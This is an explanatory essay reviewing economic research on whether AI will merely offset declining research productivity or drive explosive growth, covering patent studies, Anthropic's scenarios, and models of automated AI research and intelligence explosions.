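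If AI instead makes research effort grow by 30% a year indefinitely, productivity growth approaches 10% a year, which is 30% divided by β. Growth is lower at first than after a tenfold jump, at only 1.3% after a year, but after six years it is about 4% on both paths. Growth statistics from that year alone could not show whether a boom was fading or still building, so it would be more useful to know whether research effort was still growing.

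The dispute is therefore over whether AI gives research effort a one-time jump or makes it grow faster permanently. Jones finds that making human researchers better probably can't substitute for adding more of them. Schooling makes each researcher more productive, but people can't keep adding years of it, so the gain can't permanently speed up growth in research effort. AI systems don't have this limit, and developers can improve them while running more copies. For AI to only offset the decline, these gains must level off or add only a few percent a year to effective research effort. Economists who expect growth to take off reply that rising output would pay for ever more AI researchers.

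### Who expects an offset

Economists more often suggest that AI might only sustain growth than predict that it will. In 2023, Charles Jones wrote that AI might simply "postpone a slowdown for several more decades". In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he suggested that it might allow 2% growth to continue for another 50 years. But he called this the pessimistic view and the "worst case scenario", and said he found the case for profound change over 25 years persuasive.

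Charles Jones takes a similar position in his later work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, though weak links would delay the gains. In related slides, he labels the offset a "pessimistic view, but possible". In an earlier abstract of the essay, he treats the offset as closer to a lower bound, writing that AI should "at a minimum" continue the economic transformation of the past century.

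In *AI in Research & Development*, another San Francisco Fed talk, Benjamin Jones (2026) also asked whether AI "just sustains" the past rate of progress or whether progress now goes faster. He went on to forecast limited acceleration rather than an offset, arguing that AI could speed up research but that the tasks it cannot do would probably prevent a radical speedup.

Some writers do make forecasts that come closer to one:

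- Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, sees strong reasons to expect only modest effects on total growth for a decade or two.
- The Conference Board, a business research group, expects US GDP to grow by 1.9% a year between 2025 and 2039, down from 2.4% since 2000. As Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* reports, it expects investment and AI-driven productivity to make up for only part of the drag from an ageing population, lower immigration and fiscal pressures.
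- The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) predicts a speed-up that could be dramatic but would not last.

Only the Conference Board quantifies the outcome, and it forecasts a partial offset. But its forecast is of total GDP, whose growth slows when the workforce grows more slowly, even if productivity growth holds steady. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can make up for falling research productivity.

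*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed mostly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how quickly AI would progress.

### The US government's goal for research productivity

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that connects supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments. Its goal is to make US research in science and engineering twice as productive, and double its impact, within ten years, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

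Officials have since described the goal's scope in different ways. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, applies the goal to the whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" of the United States. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the first anniversary, refers to "American scientific productivity and impact". It lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. These figures do not measure the programme's effect on research productivity.

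The launch announcement doesn't explain how the government will measure productivity, and IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* recommends that Congress require clarity about the mission's concrete goals. How productivity is defined makes a large difference. Suppose success means making every researcher twice as effective over ten years, which is equivalent to doubling research effort on top of its usual growth. In the example with β at 3, productivity growth would rise from 1% to about 1.8% by the tenth year and then gradually fall back toward 1%, leaving productivity 26% higher than it would otherwise have been.

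The goal is far more ambitious by the measure of research productivity that Bloom and colleagues use. They found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so doubling it in ten would leave it 3.4 times as high as that trend implies. If human research effort grew by 3% a year over that decade, and the government counted only human effort, productivity growth would have to reach 2.7% a year. The mission could therefore make every researcher twice as effective without coming close to doubling research productivity by this measure.

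### Whether a temporary boom would count as an offset

The main objection to the offset view is that even a temporary boom could be too large to describe as AI only keeping the economy on its usual path. In the tenfold example, productivity rises by about 65% in the first ten years, compared with about 11% without AI. Growth averages 5% a year over that decade and stays above its old rate for much longer.

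This objection is a sound reply to anyone who dismisses AI's contribution because it would be a level effect. Jones himself attributes more than 80% of American growth since the 1950s to level effects. A sudden tenfold rise in effective research effort would accelerate growth before it returned to the old rate.

The offset view therefore depends on research effort rising gradually. At 3% a year, effort takes about 77 years to increase tenfold. A tenfold increase that arrived overnight would produce 10% growth, but the same increase spread over 77 years would hold growth at 1%, provided that people added no further effort.

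Productivity may rise more slowly than the example assumes, because new researchers may duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, the long-run predictions are the same, but a tenfold jump raises productivity growth to only 3.2% instead of 10%. Growth then falls to 2.4% after ten years and 2% after 20. Productivity still eventually reaches the same level, 2.15 times what it would have been.

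New ideas also take time to affect the economy. In his 2025 talk, Charles Jones pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to have their full effect because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work. Even if AI produced a burst of discoveries, the gains in measured productivity could therefore be spread over several decades. And if AI can do only some research tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour will raise effective research effort less than tenfold.

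History gives the offset view some further support. Many of the great inventions of the past 150 years improved scientific instruments or automated part of research, as Charles Jones notes in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, yet none changed America's long-run growth rate. But people still did much of the research, so the past record is a weaker guide if AI can replace researchers as well as assist them.

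An exact offset would also be a coincidence, because nothing in the model makes AI research grow at the rate needed to make up for slower growth in human effort. If human effort stopped growing and AI made total research effort grow by 1% a year, productivity growth would fall to about 0.3%. If total research effort instead grew by 6% a year, productivity growth would double to 2%.

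## The case that ideas are not what limits growth

The argument for an offset depends on ideas having become harder to find, which some economists think is a misreading of the evidence. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Tadepalli imagines plant breeders who keep developing better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying a new variety is risky. Crop yields would stagnate and measured research productivity would fall, even though the breeders were as inventive as ever. If the whole economy has this problem, AI that produces more ideas would do little for growth.

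### Separating research from growth

The main evidence comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which links US patents to the Census Bureau's records of private employers outside farming to follow firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending at these firms roughly tripled after inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Bloom and colleagues found the same divergence in their own data.

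Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from productivity growth, so their method can't distinguish a failure to find ideas from a failure to use them. Fort and colleagues count patents instead, which lets them estimate separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow when they get more patents.

### From research to patents

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their late-1970s level by 2012–2016. The rise would have been larger if Fort and colleagues had divided spending by skilled wages, as Bloom and colleagues do. However, it depends on including private companies. Among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies used, the ratio ended lower than it began. But listed companies now account for a smaller share of patents, and manufacturers' share fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in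 the 2010s, so a study of only listed companies or only manufacturers misses much of recent invention.

Because a change in the mix of firms could distort the ratio, Fort and colleagues estimated how a firm's patents change when its own research spending changes. A 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in 2012–2016. The association also stayed flat or strengthened over time for nearly every other measure of research and patent quality they tried. These results don't prove that the research caused the patents.

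Their third test, of whether firms now get fewer patents than they once did after accounting for how much research they do, gives weaker support. Only two of 18 versions showed a clear decline, but those two use familiar measures, comparing ordinary patent counts with research spending and with total payroll. In the version with research spending, patents grew much more slowly than the increase in research and patents' stronger response to it would predict. Fort and colleagues accept that this somewhat supports the view that patents are getting harder to find.

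### Breakthrough patents and their stock-market value

A simple count of patents gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the telephone. To find the important patents, Fort and colleagues use citations from other firms and a method that Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues developed for comparing patent texts. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of patents in the previous five years but resembles that of patents in the next five, which means it was both new and influential. Patents count as breakthroughs if their scores, adjusted for differences between years, are in the top 5% since 1836. Tadepalli notes that high scorers include the elevator, the typewriter and frozen foods.

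Tadepalli also reports that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. That figure comes from the 2025 version of the research and omits a surge around 1990, as personal computers and the internet spread, and the steep drop that followed. In the 2026 version, Fort and colleagues say only that breakthroughs per dollar ended above their starting level. They add that the rise and fall fits the idea that research in any one technology has diminishing returns until a new technology opens up.

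In the earlier version, which has the same title, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) also used a measure of patents' financial value based on how much a company's share price rises, beyond its normal movements, on the day it receives a patent. In the late 1970s, 10% more research spending was associated with almost 3% more patent value. By the 2010s, it was associated with no increase.

In the estimates, the extra patent value that came with extra research fell for listed companies' patents in general, not specifically for breakthroughs. Tadepalli interprets this more broadly, to mean that the average patent has lost value, so that firms make better technologies but earn less from them. But after accounting for research, the value of listed companies' patents rose over time.

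Fort and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker response: new ideas may take sales from a company's existing products or from its rivals, and dominant companies may restrict output or buy up competitors. A share price also reflects only what the patent's owner expects to earn. Blocking a competitor can make a patent valuable even if it has little scientific merit. If other firms get most of the benefit from an important patent, it can be worth little to its owner.

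### From patents to growth

The 2025 version estimated the link between patents and growth only for listed companies. With data on all patenting firms, Fort and colleagues found that the link had strengthened. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. This makes it harder to argue that firms have become worse at profiting from their own ideas.

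Growth from other sources did weaken. The table divides the sales growth of patenting firms into the parts predicted by changes in their patents and employment, and the rest. Growth is the five-year change in sales as a percentage of the average of starting and final sales.

| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5% | 1 | 9 | −15 |
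| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27% | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict between 1 and 4 points of growth in every period, and about a quarter of all growth over the 40 years. Other factors reduced growth most in 1977–1982. Their contribution then rose to a peak of 19 points in 1987–1992 and fell below zero after 2007. That peak is partly due to the Census Bureau beginning to cover finance in 1992.

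Like TFP, this last column is a remainder, so it includes the effects of recessions and anything else that affected patenting firms in general. Fort and colleagues don't identify what caused its decline, but they suggest that firms may now benefit less from other firms' ideas.

### What might be holding growth back

Tadepalli mainly blames falling allocative efficiency, meaning that less market share goes to the more productive firms. Suppose two firms each employ half the workforce, and one produces 100 units per worker while the other produces 60, for an average of 80. If both become 10% more productive, the average rises by 10%. If the better firm also grows to 55% of the workforce, the average rises by almost 13%, but if it shrinks to 45%, the average rises by only about 7%.

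Tadepalli cites a 2017 study by Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, which found that the average American firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. That would slow growth without any shortage of ideas, but only while the shift continued. Once market shares stop changing, average productivity again grows as fast as productivity within firms. Less productive firms would have to keep gaining market share for this to hold growth down for many decades.

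Another explanation is that weaker firms no longer catch up with the leaders as quickly. Akcigit and Ates used an economic model to compare four possible causes of the decline in business dynamism, the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and slower catching up. In their model, slower catching up accounted for almost all of the decline. They interpret this as a sign that knowledge spreads more slowly between firms. Tadepalli points out that the model includes only the chance that a weaker firm catches up, whatever the reason. The Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) also attributes the decline to distortions in competition that stop knowledge from spreading.

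Falling allocative efficiency, in which customers and workers don't move to the best firms, is a different problem from slower catching up, in which the best methods don't reach the other firms. Tadepalli treats the two as much the same. Goldschlag and Ozimek, in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, describe evidence of slower catching up, with market leaders pulling further ahead of their competitors in productivity. Goldschlag also worked on the patent study.

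Their essay adds two other possible causes of the decline in dynamism. Slower growth in the labour supply has reduced the rate at which people start firms, and large companies may use political influence to hold back competitors. But Goldschlag's earlier work with Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone couldn't explain the decline.

### Whether patents are a fair count of ideas

The number of patents per research dollar could rise without firms having more ideas. The law might change, examiners might become more lenient, or firms might want large collections of patents to deter lawsuits.

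Fort and colleagues defend their use of patents in three ways. Their estimates of how patents respond to research adjust for changes that affect all firms in the same period. They ignore a company's citations of its own patents, since these may reflect an effort to block competitors. They also argue that if patents had become worse, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, but it strengthened.

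The last defence is the most persuasive, but it isn't conclusive. Growth could lead to patents as well as the reverse, because successful firms may have more money to spend on patent lawyers. The adjustment for common changes also wouldn't correct for a growing eagerness to patent among the firms that do most research. And firms keep many inventions secret rather than patenting them. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these unpatented ideas could be the ones that matter most for growth and that they may have become harder to find.

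*The Creativity Decline* (Kalyani, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the text of patents. It measures a patent's creativity by the share of its two-word technical phrases that had not appeared in earlier patents. For example, patents about "cloud computing" counted as creative in 2007, when the phrase first appeared in patents, but as derivative afterwards (St. Louis Fed, *The Innovation Puzzle*). By this measure, the creativity of American patents has dropped sharply, and only creative patents are associated with significant gains in a firm's productivity.

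Kalyani's measure considers only whether a patent introduces new language, while the breakthrough measure also requires later patents to resemble it. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that different ways of representing the same patent texts can lead to opposite conclusions about whether inventions are becoming more alike. Text alone is therefore not secure evidence for either the growth in breakthroughs or the decline in creativity.

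*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) measures how research affects a firm's output and productivity without relying on patents. It uses census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s. It also argues that if research productivity within firms had fallen by 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but research spending grew.

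The argument about managers is not conclusive. A company may reasonably spend more on research that has become harder if each improvement is worth more to its customers, as happened with computer chips. The doubling of returns is stronger evidence, but it measures the benefit to the company that does the research, and that benefit can include sales taken from competitors.

Ando and colleagues themselves think that competitors' innovations now make a firm's ideas obsolete sooner. For example, VisiCalc, a 1979 spreadsheet program, soon faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead to a program from Lotus. The winner of such a contest can profit greatly from research even if total productivity rises much less. Ando and colleagues infer that ideas become obsolete faster partly by ruling out other explanations for high returns, such as higher interest rates or taxes, since both fell. They also support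 the claim with estimates of how firms respond to their rivals' research.

### How both findings can be true

Patents per research dollar can rise while research productivity falls, because research productivity is the percentage growth in the stock of ideas per unit of research effort. Suppose an economy has 100 ideas and each unit of effort adds 10, so the stock grows by 10% per unit. Later it has 300 ideas and each unit adds 15. Researchers now find 50% more ideas per unit of effort, but the stock grows by only 5%, so research productivity has halved.

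This happens when β is between 0 and 1, as it is for computer chips. In the example, β is about 0.63. That is far below the 3.1 for the American economy, but the 0.63 is based on ideas measured in patents and the 3.1 on ideas measured in TFP. If the stock of patents had to double five times for TFP to double once, a β of 0.63 for patents would correspond to about 3.1 for TFP.

Fort and colleagues distinguish the number of new patents from the growth rate of the total patent stock, which they say has also risen since the 1970s, although it has fluctuated over the past century. This counts against the simplest prediction, that patent growth will steadily fade. But research effort also rose, so unless patent growth rose just as fast, each unit of effort produced less percentage growth.

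They also offer two other reasons why growth hasn't risen with research. Breakthroughs arrive unpredictably, and American companies increasingly design products at home and make them abroad, so sales by their US operations reflect only part of the benefit. Both would make the returns to research look lower than they are.

But problems with adoption and competition can't explain every fall in research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip measures what manufacturers can make, regardless of how many customers buy the chip or which firm has the largest market share, yet research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18. In the work of Akcigit and Ates, the loss of business dynamism became important around 1980, but research productivity in the economy as a whole began to fall long before then.

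Those who doubt that ideas are harder to find can answer that chips and crops are mature fields, while the census data include firms in newer fields. This is a good reason not to apply the results for chips to the whole economy. Overall, the evidence suggests that many fields have diminishing returns and that weaker competition and slower adoption may have added to the slowdown of recent decades, but it doesn't show that ideas were never a constraint.

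### What this would mean for AI

Goldschlag and Ozimek apply the argument to the prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses". They point out that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth remained weak. Adding millions of AI researchers therefore might not produce a boom if something else holds growth back.

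But evidence that ideas are still easy to find would, by itself, suggest that AI can raise growth. If β were zero, adding AI researchers would raise the growth rate permanently. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that firms can't use the additional ideas or that the benefits don't spread, and the 2026 findings support only part of that claim. Firms that obtain more patents still grow faster, so AI that helped them invent more should add something to growth.

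AI's effect on growth might be modest compared with the forces working against it. In 2007–2012, patents predicted 2 percentage points of sales growth, but total sales still fell by 6%. If AI had doubled the contribution from patents and nothing else had changed, sales would have fallen by 4%. This calculation leaves out the benefits to firms that use other companies' ideas, which are essential in growth theory. Those benefits could make AI's effect much larger, but they may also have weakened.

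AI could also raise growth without producing new research ideas. Goldschlag and Ozimek accept that it may reduce the cost of providing goods and services, and Fort and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude as a technology that can raise productivity in many firms at once. AI could speed up the adoption of existing methods too, if it gave weaker firms expertise that only leading firms now have.

In the example of two firms that produce 100 and 60 units per worker, average output would rise from 80 to 100 if the weaker firm caught up completely. Spread over ten years, this would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, enough to restore or exceed earlier rates. But this is a level effect, so the extra growth would end once the weaker firm had caught up. If the leading firms made better use of AI than their competitors, the gap would widen instead.

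## The case that automated research will make growth take off

Some AI developers expect growth far above anything the richest economies have sustained. In January 2026, Dario Amodei said that AI could bring GDP growth of 5% to 10% a year along with high unemployment, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared*. Some accounts put his figure at 10% to 15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted growth of 30% a year or more in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

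Most people in the AI industry expect much slower growth. In Karger and colleagues' March 2026 survey, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, forecast GDP growth of 2.5% a year.

The usual argument for a take-off is that AI researchers, unlike human ones, can be bought, so economic growth can fund more research, which leads to more growth. Economists have worked out how strong this feedback must be for growth to keep speeding up.

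### Anthropic's economic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme case for the American economy up to 2030, and attaches no probabilities to them. GDP in 2030 is higher than it would have been without AI by 1.6% in the modest case, 8.3% in the substantial case and 32% in the extreme case. Annual growth reaches 15% in the extreme case, in line with the highest figure attributed to Amodei.

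However, automated research contributes very little to that 15%. Most of it comes from AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work, such as office, sales and professional tasks. In this model, AI helps research mainly by making the economy richer, which increases the research budget. If GDP is 5% higher, the budget is also 5% higher, and the stock of ideas grows at most 5% faster, at 1.05% a year instead of 1%. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The extra funding would raise it by about 10%, but that would take decades.

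Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The model therefore can't produce explosive growth, whatever its inputs. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the scenarios, says the extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself. It also reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might understate AI's effect on technological progress. The 15% figure is therefore poor evidence for or against a take-off driven by research.

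### How output once fed back into research

The feedback that could cause a take-off has a precedent. In the distant past, world output grew by about 0.03% a year. That rate took thousands of years to reach 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the acceleration to a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas.

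The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Higher output no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to more researchers. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% per person a year.

Higher output still buys more machines, but machines have not been able to replace researchers. AI that could do so would restore the loop in a new form:

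1. New ideas raise output.
2. Part of the extra output buys more computer chips.
3. The chips run more AI researchers.
4. The AI researchers find more new ideas.

Each round of discoveries makes the next one harder, so the loop accelerates growth only if each round also funds enough additional AI researchers to make up for the added difficulty.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and says the same of stagnation. The long historical record can't settle the matter. A simple curve fitted to estimates of world output over 12,000 years reaches infinity by 2047, while the last 150 years of American data suggest that growth will continue at 2% a year indefinitely. In a survey that Davidson cites, all the economists were at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, but the survey did not ask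 them to consider advanced AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which reviews these arguments, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Automating research without automating production

Aghion and colleagues analysed the loop mathematically. In one of their examples, machines take over every task in producing goods. The economy can then grow by building machines that build more machines, and the growth rate keeps rising as the machines improve, a pattern called a Type I explosion.

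In another example, machines do all the research while people still work in production. Output can then become infinite by some date, a Type II explosion, but only if β is below 1. If ideas get harder to find more steeply than that, growth slows even though no human researchers are needed. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond".

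The estimate of β for the American economy is 3.1, well above this limit. Suppose AI does all research and TFP doubles. If labour earns 60% of national income, output eventually rises about 3.2 times (2^(1/0.6)), because a more productive economy also builds up more capital. The economy can then afford about 3.2 times as many AI researchers, but it needs 8.6 times as many to keep growing at the same rate, so growth slows.

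Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion with a slightly simpler model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). With the American estimate, automating research alone would raise long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population stopped growing, productivity would eventually stop growing too.

A large temporary boom could still come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months.

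### Automating production as well

The loop becomes much stronger if AI also does other kinds of work, because each discovery then increases output by more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that growth explodes if doubling all machines, including AI, raises output by more than about 60%. This threshold assumes that ideas get harder to find as steeply as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

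For growth to take off in a standard model, machines must account for 68% of production costs. Their share is now about 40%, so AI would have to take over nearly half of the work that people do outside research, as well as all research.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth dramatically in nearly every model they review, even without automated research. Limited land and other natural resources would slow growth but still allow a large increase. If resources account for 5% of production costs and machines for the other 95%, long-run growth is more than ten times as fast as when machines account for a third of costs.

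*Explosive growth from AI automation* also argues that growth could take off, even without new ideas. It estimates that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the computing needed to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year.

The case for a take-off is therefore strongest if AI can do most work, not only research. A take-off driven by automated research alone requires a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly and each discovery makes much more research effort available.

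### Research that improves AI itself

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that AI research is such a field. Korinek is also one of the four authors. He now works at the Anthropic Institute, which published the scenarios, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.

Their model divides research into three sectors. Software research lets AI do more work with the same amount of computing, hardware research provides more computing per dollar, and general research raises TFP. The sectors form a network because AI can work in all of them. A better chip, for example, makes it cheaper to run AI researchers who work on software, medicine or the next chip.

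The amount of AI labour in the economy depends on three things:

AI labour = spending on chips × hardware efficiency × software efficiency

Doubling the efficiency of either hardware or software therefore doubles AI labour, even if spending on chips stays the same. The table compares this gain with the extra research effort each sector needs after its efficiency doubles. The comparison assumes that AI does all the research in that sector and nothing elsewhere.

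| Sector | β | Research effort needed to keep growth constant | AI labour available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Software research | 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

In hardware, each doubling provides far more AI labour than the next one requires, so progress speeds up. In software, each doubling provides exactly enough for the next, and in general research it provides far too little.

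### The condition for explosive growth

In practice, AI may do some of the tasks in every sector. Davidson and colleagues combine the sectors in a single condition. Growth is explosive if:

fY + fS ÷ βS + fH ÷ βH + fA ÷ ((1 − α) × βA) > 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- fY is the share of human tasks in the production of goods and services that AI has taken over.
- fS, fH and fA are the corresponding shares in software, hardware and general research.
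- βS, βH and βA are the values of β in those three kinds of research.
- α is capital's share of national income, so 1 − α is labour's share, about 0.6.

The left-hand side is the additional AI labour the economy eventually gains from an initial 1% increase. If AI does a fraction fS of software research, 1% more AI labour raises software research effort by fS%. That eventually makes software fS ÷ βS% more efficient. The same calculation applies to hardware.

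General research and production add to AI labour indirectly, by raising output, which lets the economy spend more on chips. In general research, the gain in TFP is divided by 1 − α because higher productivity also leads the economy to build more capital. If the four gains add up to more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last.

With βS at 1, βH at 0.2, βA at 3.1 and labour's share at 0.6, automating 1% of tasks in a sector adds this much to the left-hand side:

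- 0.01 in the production of goods and services
- 0.01 in software research
- 0.05 in hardware research
- 0.0054 in general research

If AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, each percentage point therefore adds 0.0754 to the total, which passes 1 at just over 13%. The next table gives the threshold for other combinations.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
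|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |
| General research only | Impossible |

Even if AI did all software research, that alone would bring the total to exactly 1, so growth would explode only if βS were slightly lower than assumed or AI also did some work elsewhere.

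Below the threshold, the loop still speeds up growth. If each round is half the size of the one before, the rounds add up to twice the original gain. If each is nine-tenths the size, they add up to ten times the original gain. Growth therefore rises steeply as the total approaches 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article on the findings by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

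### Why falling research productivity does not refute the argument

All three values of β in this calculation are positive, so the model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find in every field. Growth can still explode because research effort rises faster than the difficulty.

Research productivity would fall faster during a take-off. In chips, it has fallen by about 7% a year while chips have improved by 35% a year. With the same β, it would fall by 20% a year if AI raised the rate of improvement to 100%. The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity since 1971 is therefore compatible with a take-off, and in this model chips contribute more to a take-off than any other field.

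Past progress in chips did not make growth take off because faster computers could not replace enough of the engineers who designed chips, so chip companies had to hire more of them. If AI can do most of that engineering, growth could take off even with the same β.

AI researchers might also face a lower β than people do, and not only because they could avoid the burden of knowledge. Trammell and Korinek give several other reasons:

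- A larger research budget can pay for larger AI systems as well as more of them, whereas human researchers come one brain at a time and communicate slowly.
- Progress often comes from combining existing ideas, and an AI system may be able to consider larger combinations than a person can.
- As research expanded, it drew in people who were less suited to it on average. Developers can instead copy their best AI system as often as they like. A study by Ekerdt and Wu found that after correcting for this, a given increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by almost twice as much as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

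The first two are conjectures about systems that nobody has yet studied at scale. The third is an estimate from historical data, but even that correction would only lower β for the whole economy from 3.1 to about 1.7. In Trammell and Korinek's model, that is still too high for automated research to cause a growth explosion without other automation.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulated what would happen if AI took over all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. They set the model's starting point to match recent trends in AI progress, and output in the simulation became infinite within six years.

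Their condition helps explain this result. Full automation of software research contributes 1 to the total, and 5% automation elsewhere contributes another 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware research. The total of 1.33 is comfortably above the threshold, but without the automation outside software it would be exactly 1.

Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustrative, "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. It assumes that AI can do all software research, which is one of the main things critics doubt, and it ignores bottlenecks. It shows how quickly growth might take off if AI could do all that research and the model's other assumptions held, so it isn't a prediction that growth will take off six years from now.

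The result is also sensitive to βS. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, software research would contribute only 0.67, the total would fall to 0.99, and growth would not explode. The same change would raise the 13% threshold only to 14%, because that threshold depends mainly on hardware. If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, AI would have to do 28% of tasks across the economy.

### How long a take-off could take

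Growth will keep rising once an economy passes the threshold, but passing it doesn't determine how fast. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the point where output in the model becomes infinite.

A simple equation from Aghion and colleagues shows why. Suppose that each 1% increase in a technology raises its growth rate by k%. The time until it becomes infinite is then:

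years remaining = 1 ÷ (k × starting growth rate)

With growth of 2% a year and a k of 0.1, that takes 500 years, and doubling to 4% takes the first 250. With a k of 1, the process takes 50 years. An economy could therefore meet the condition for explosive growth and still have ordinary growth statistics for generations.

AI could move much faster because it is already improving quickly. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, and that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If a technology starts by growing 100% a year and k is 0.33, the equation gives three years. The six-year result depends on this fast initial growth as well as on the strength of the feedback.

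In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) challenges the idea that such growth would reach infinity even in theory. Equations like these assume that every improvement immediately contributes to the next one. But developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor, and a new generation of chips also requires factories. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time.

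Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. If AI researchers run on those computers and therefore work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite. But if every doubling takes at least six months, only a limited number can happen by any date, so speed stays finite. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, meaning the time each round of improvement takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

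This weakens the literal claim of a singularity within six years more than it weakens the case for very fast growth. Even with a fixed generation time, Ord finds that the growth rate can keep rising indefinitely if each improvement makes the next one proportionally larger. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite output. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how far growth would rise before the loop could no longer get shorter, which is what matters for the economy.

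### The evidence on software research

The estimates for software are the least certain part of the calculation. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the computing needed for many AI tasks has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than software efficiency, which implies a βS just below 1. If those figures are right, fully automating software research could cause an explosion even without automation elsewhere.

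But small changes in the data make a large difference to βS. If research effort doubled every year while computing requirements halved, βS would be 1. If requirements fell by two-thirds instead, the rate Davidson and colleagues give for training language models, it would be 0.63. If requirements fell by only a third, it would be 1.7, and software research could not cause an explosion by itself.

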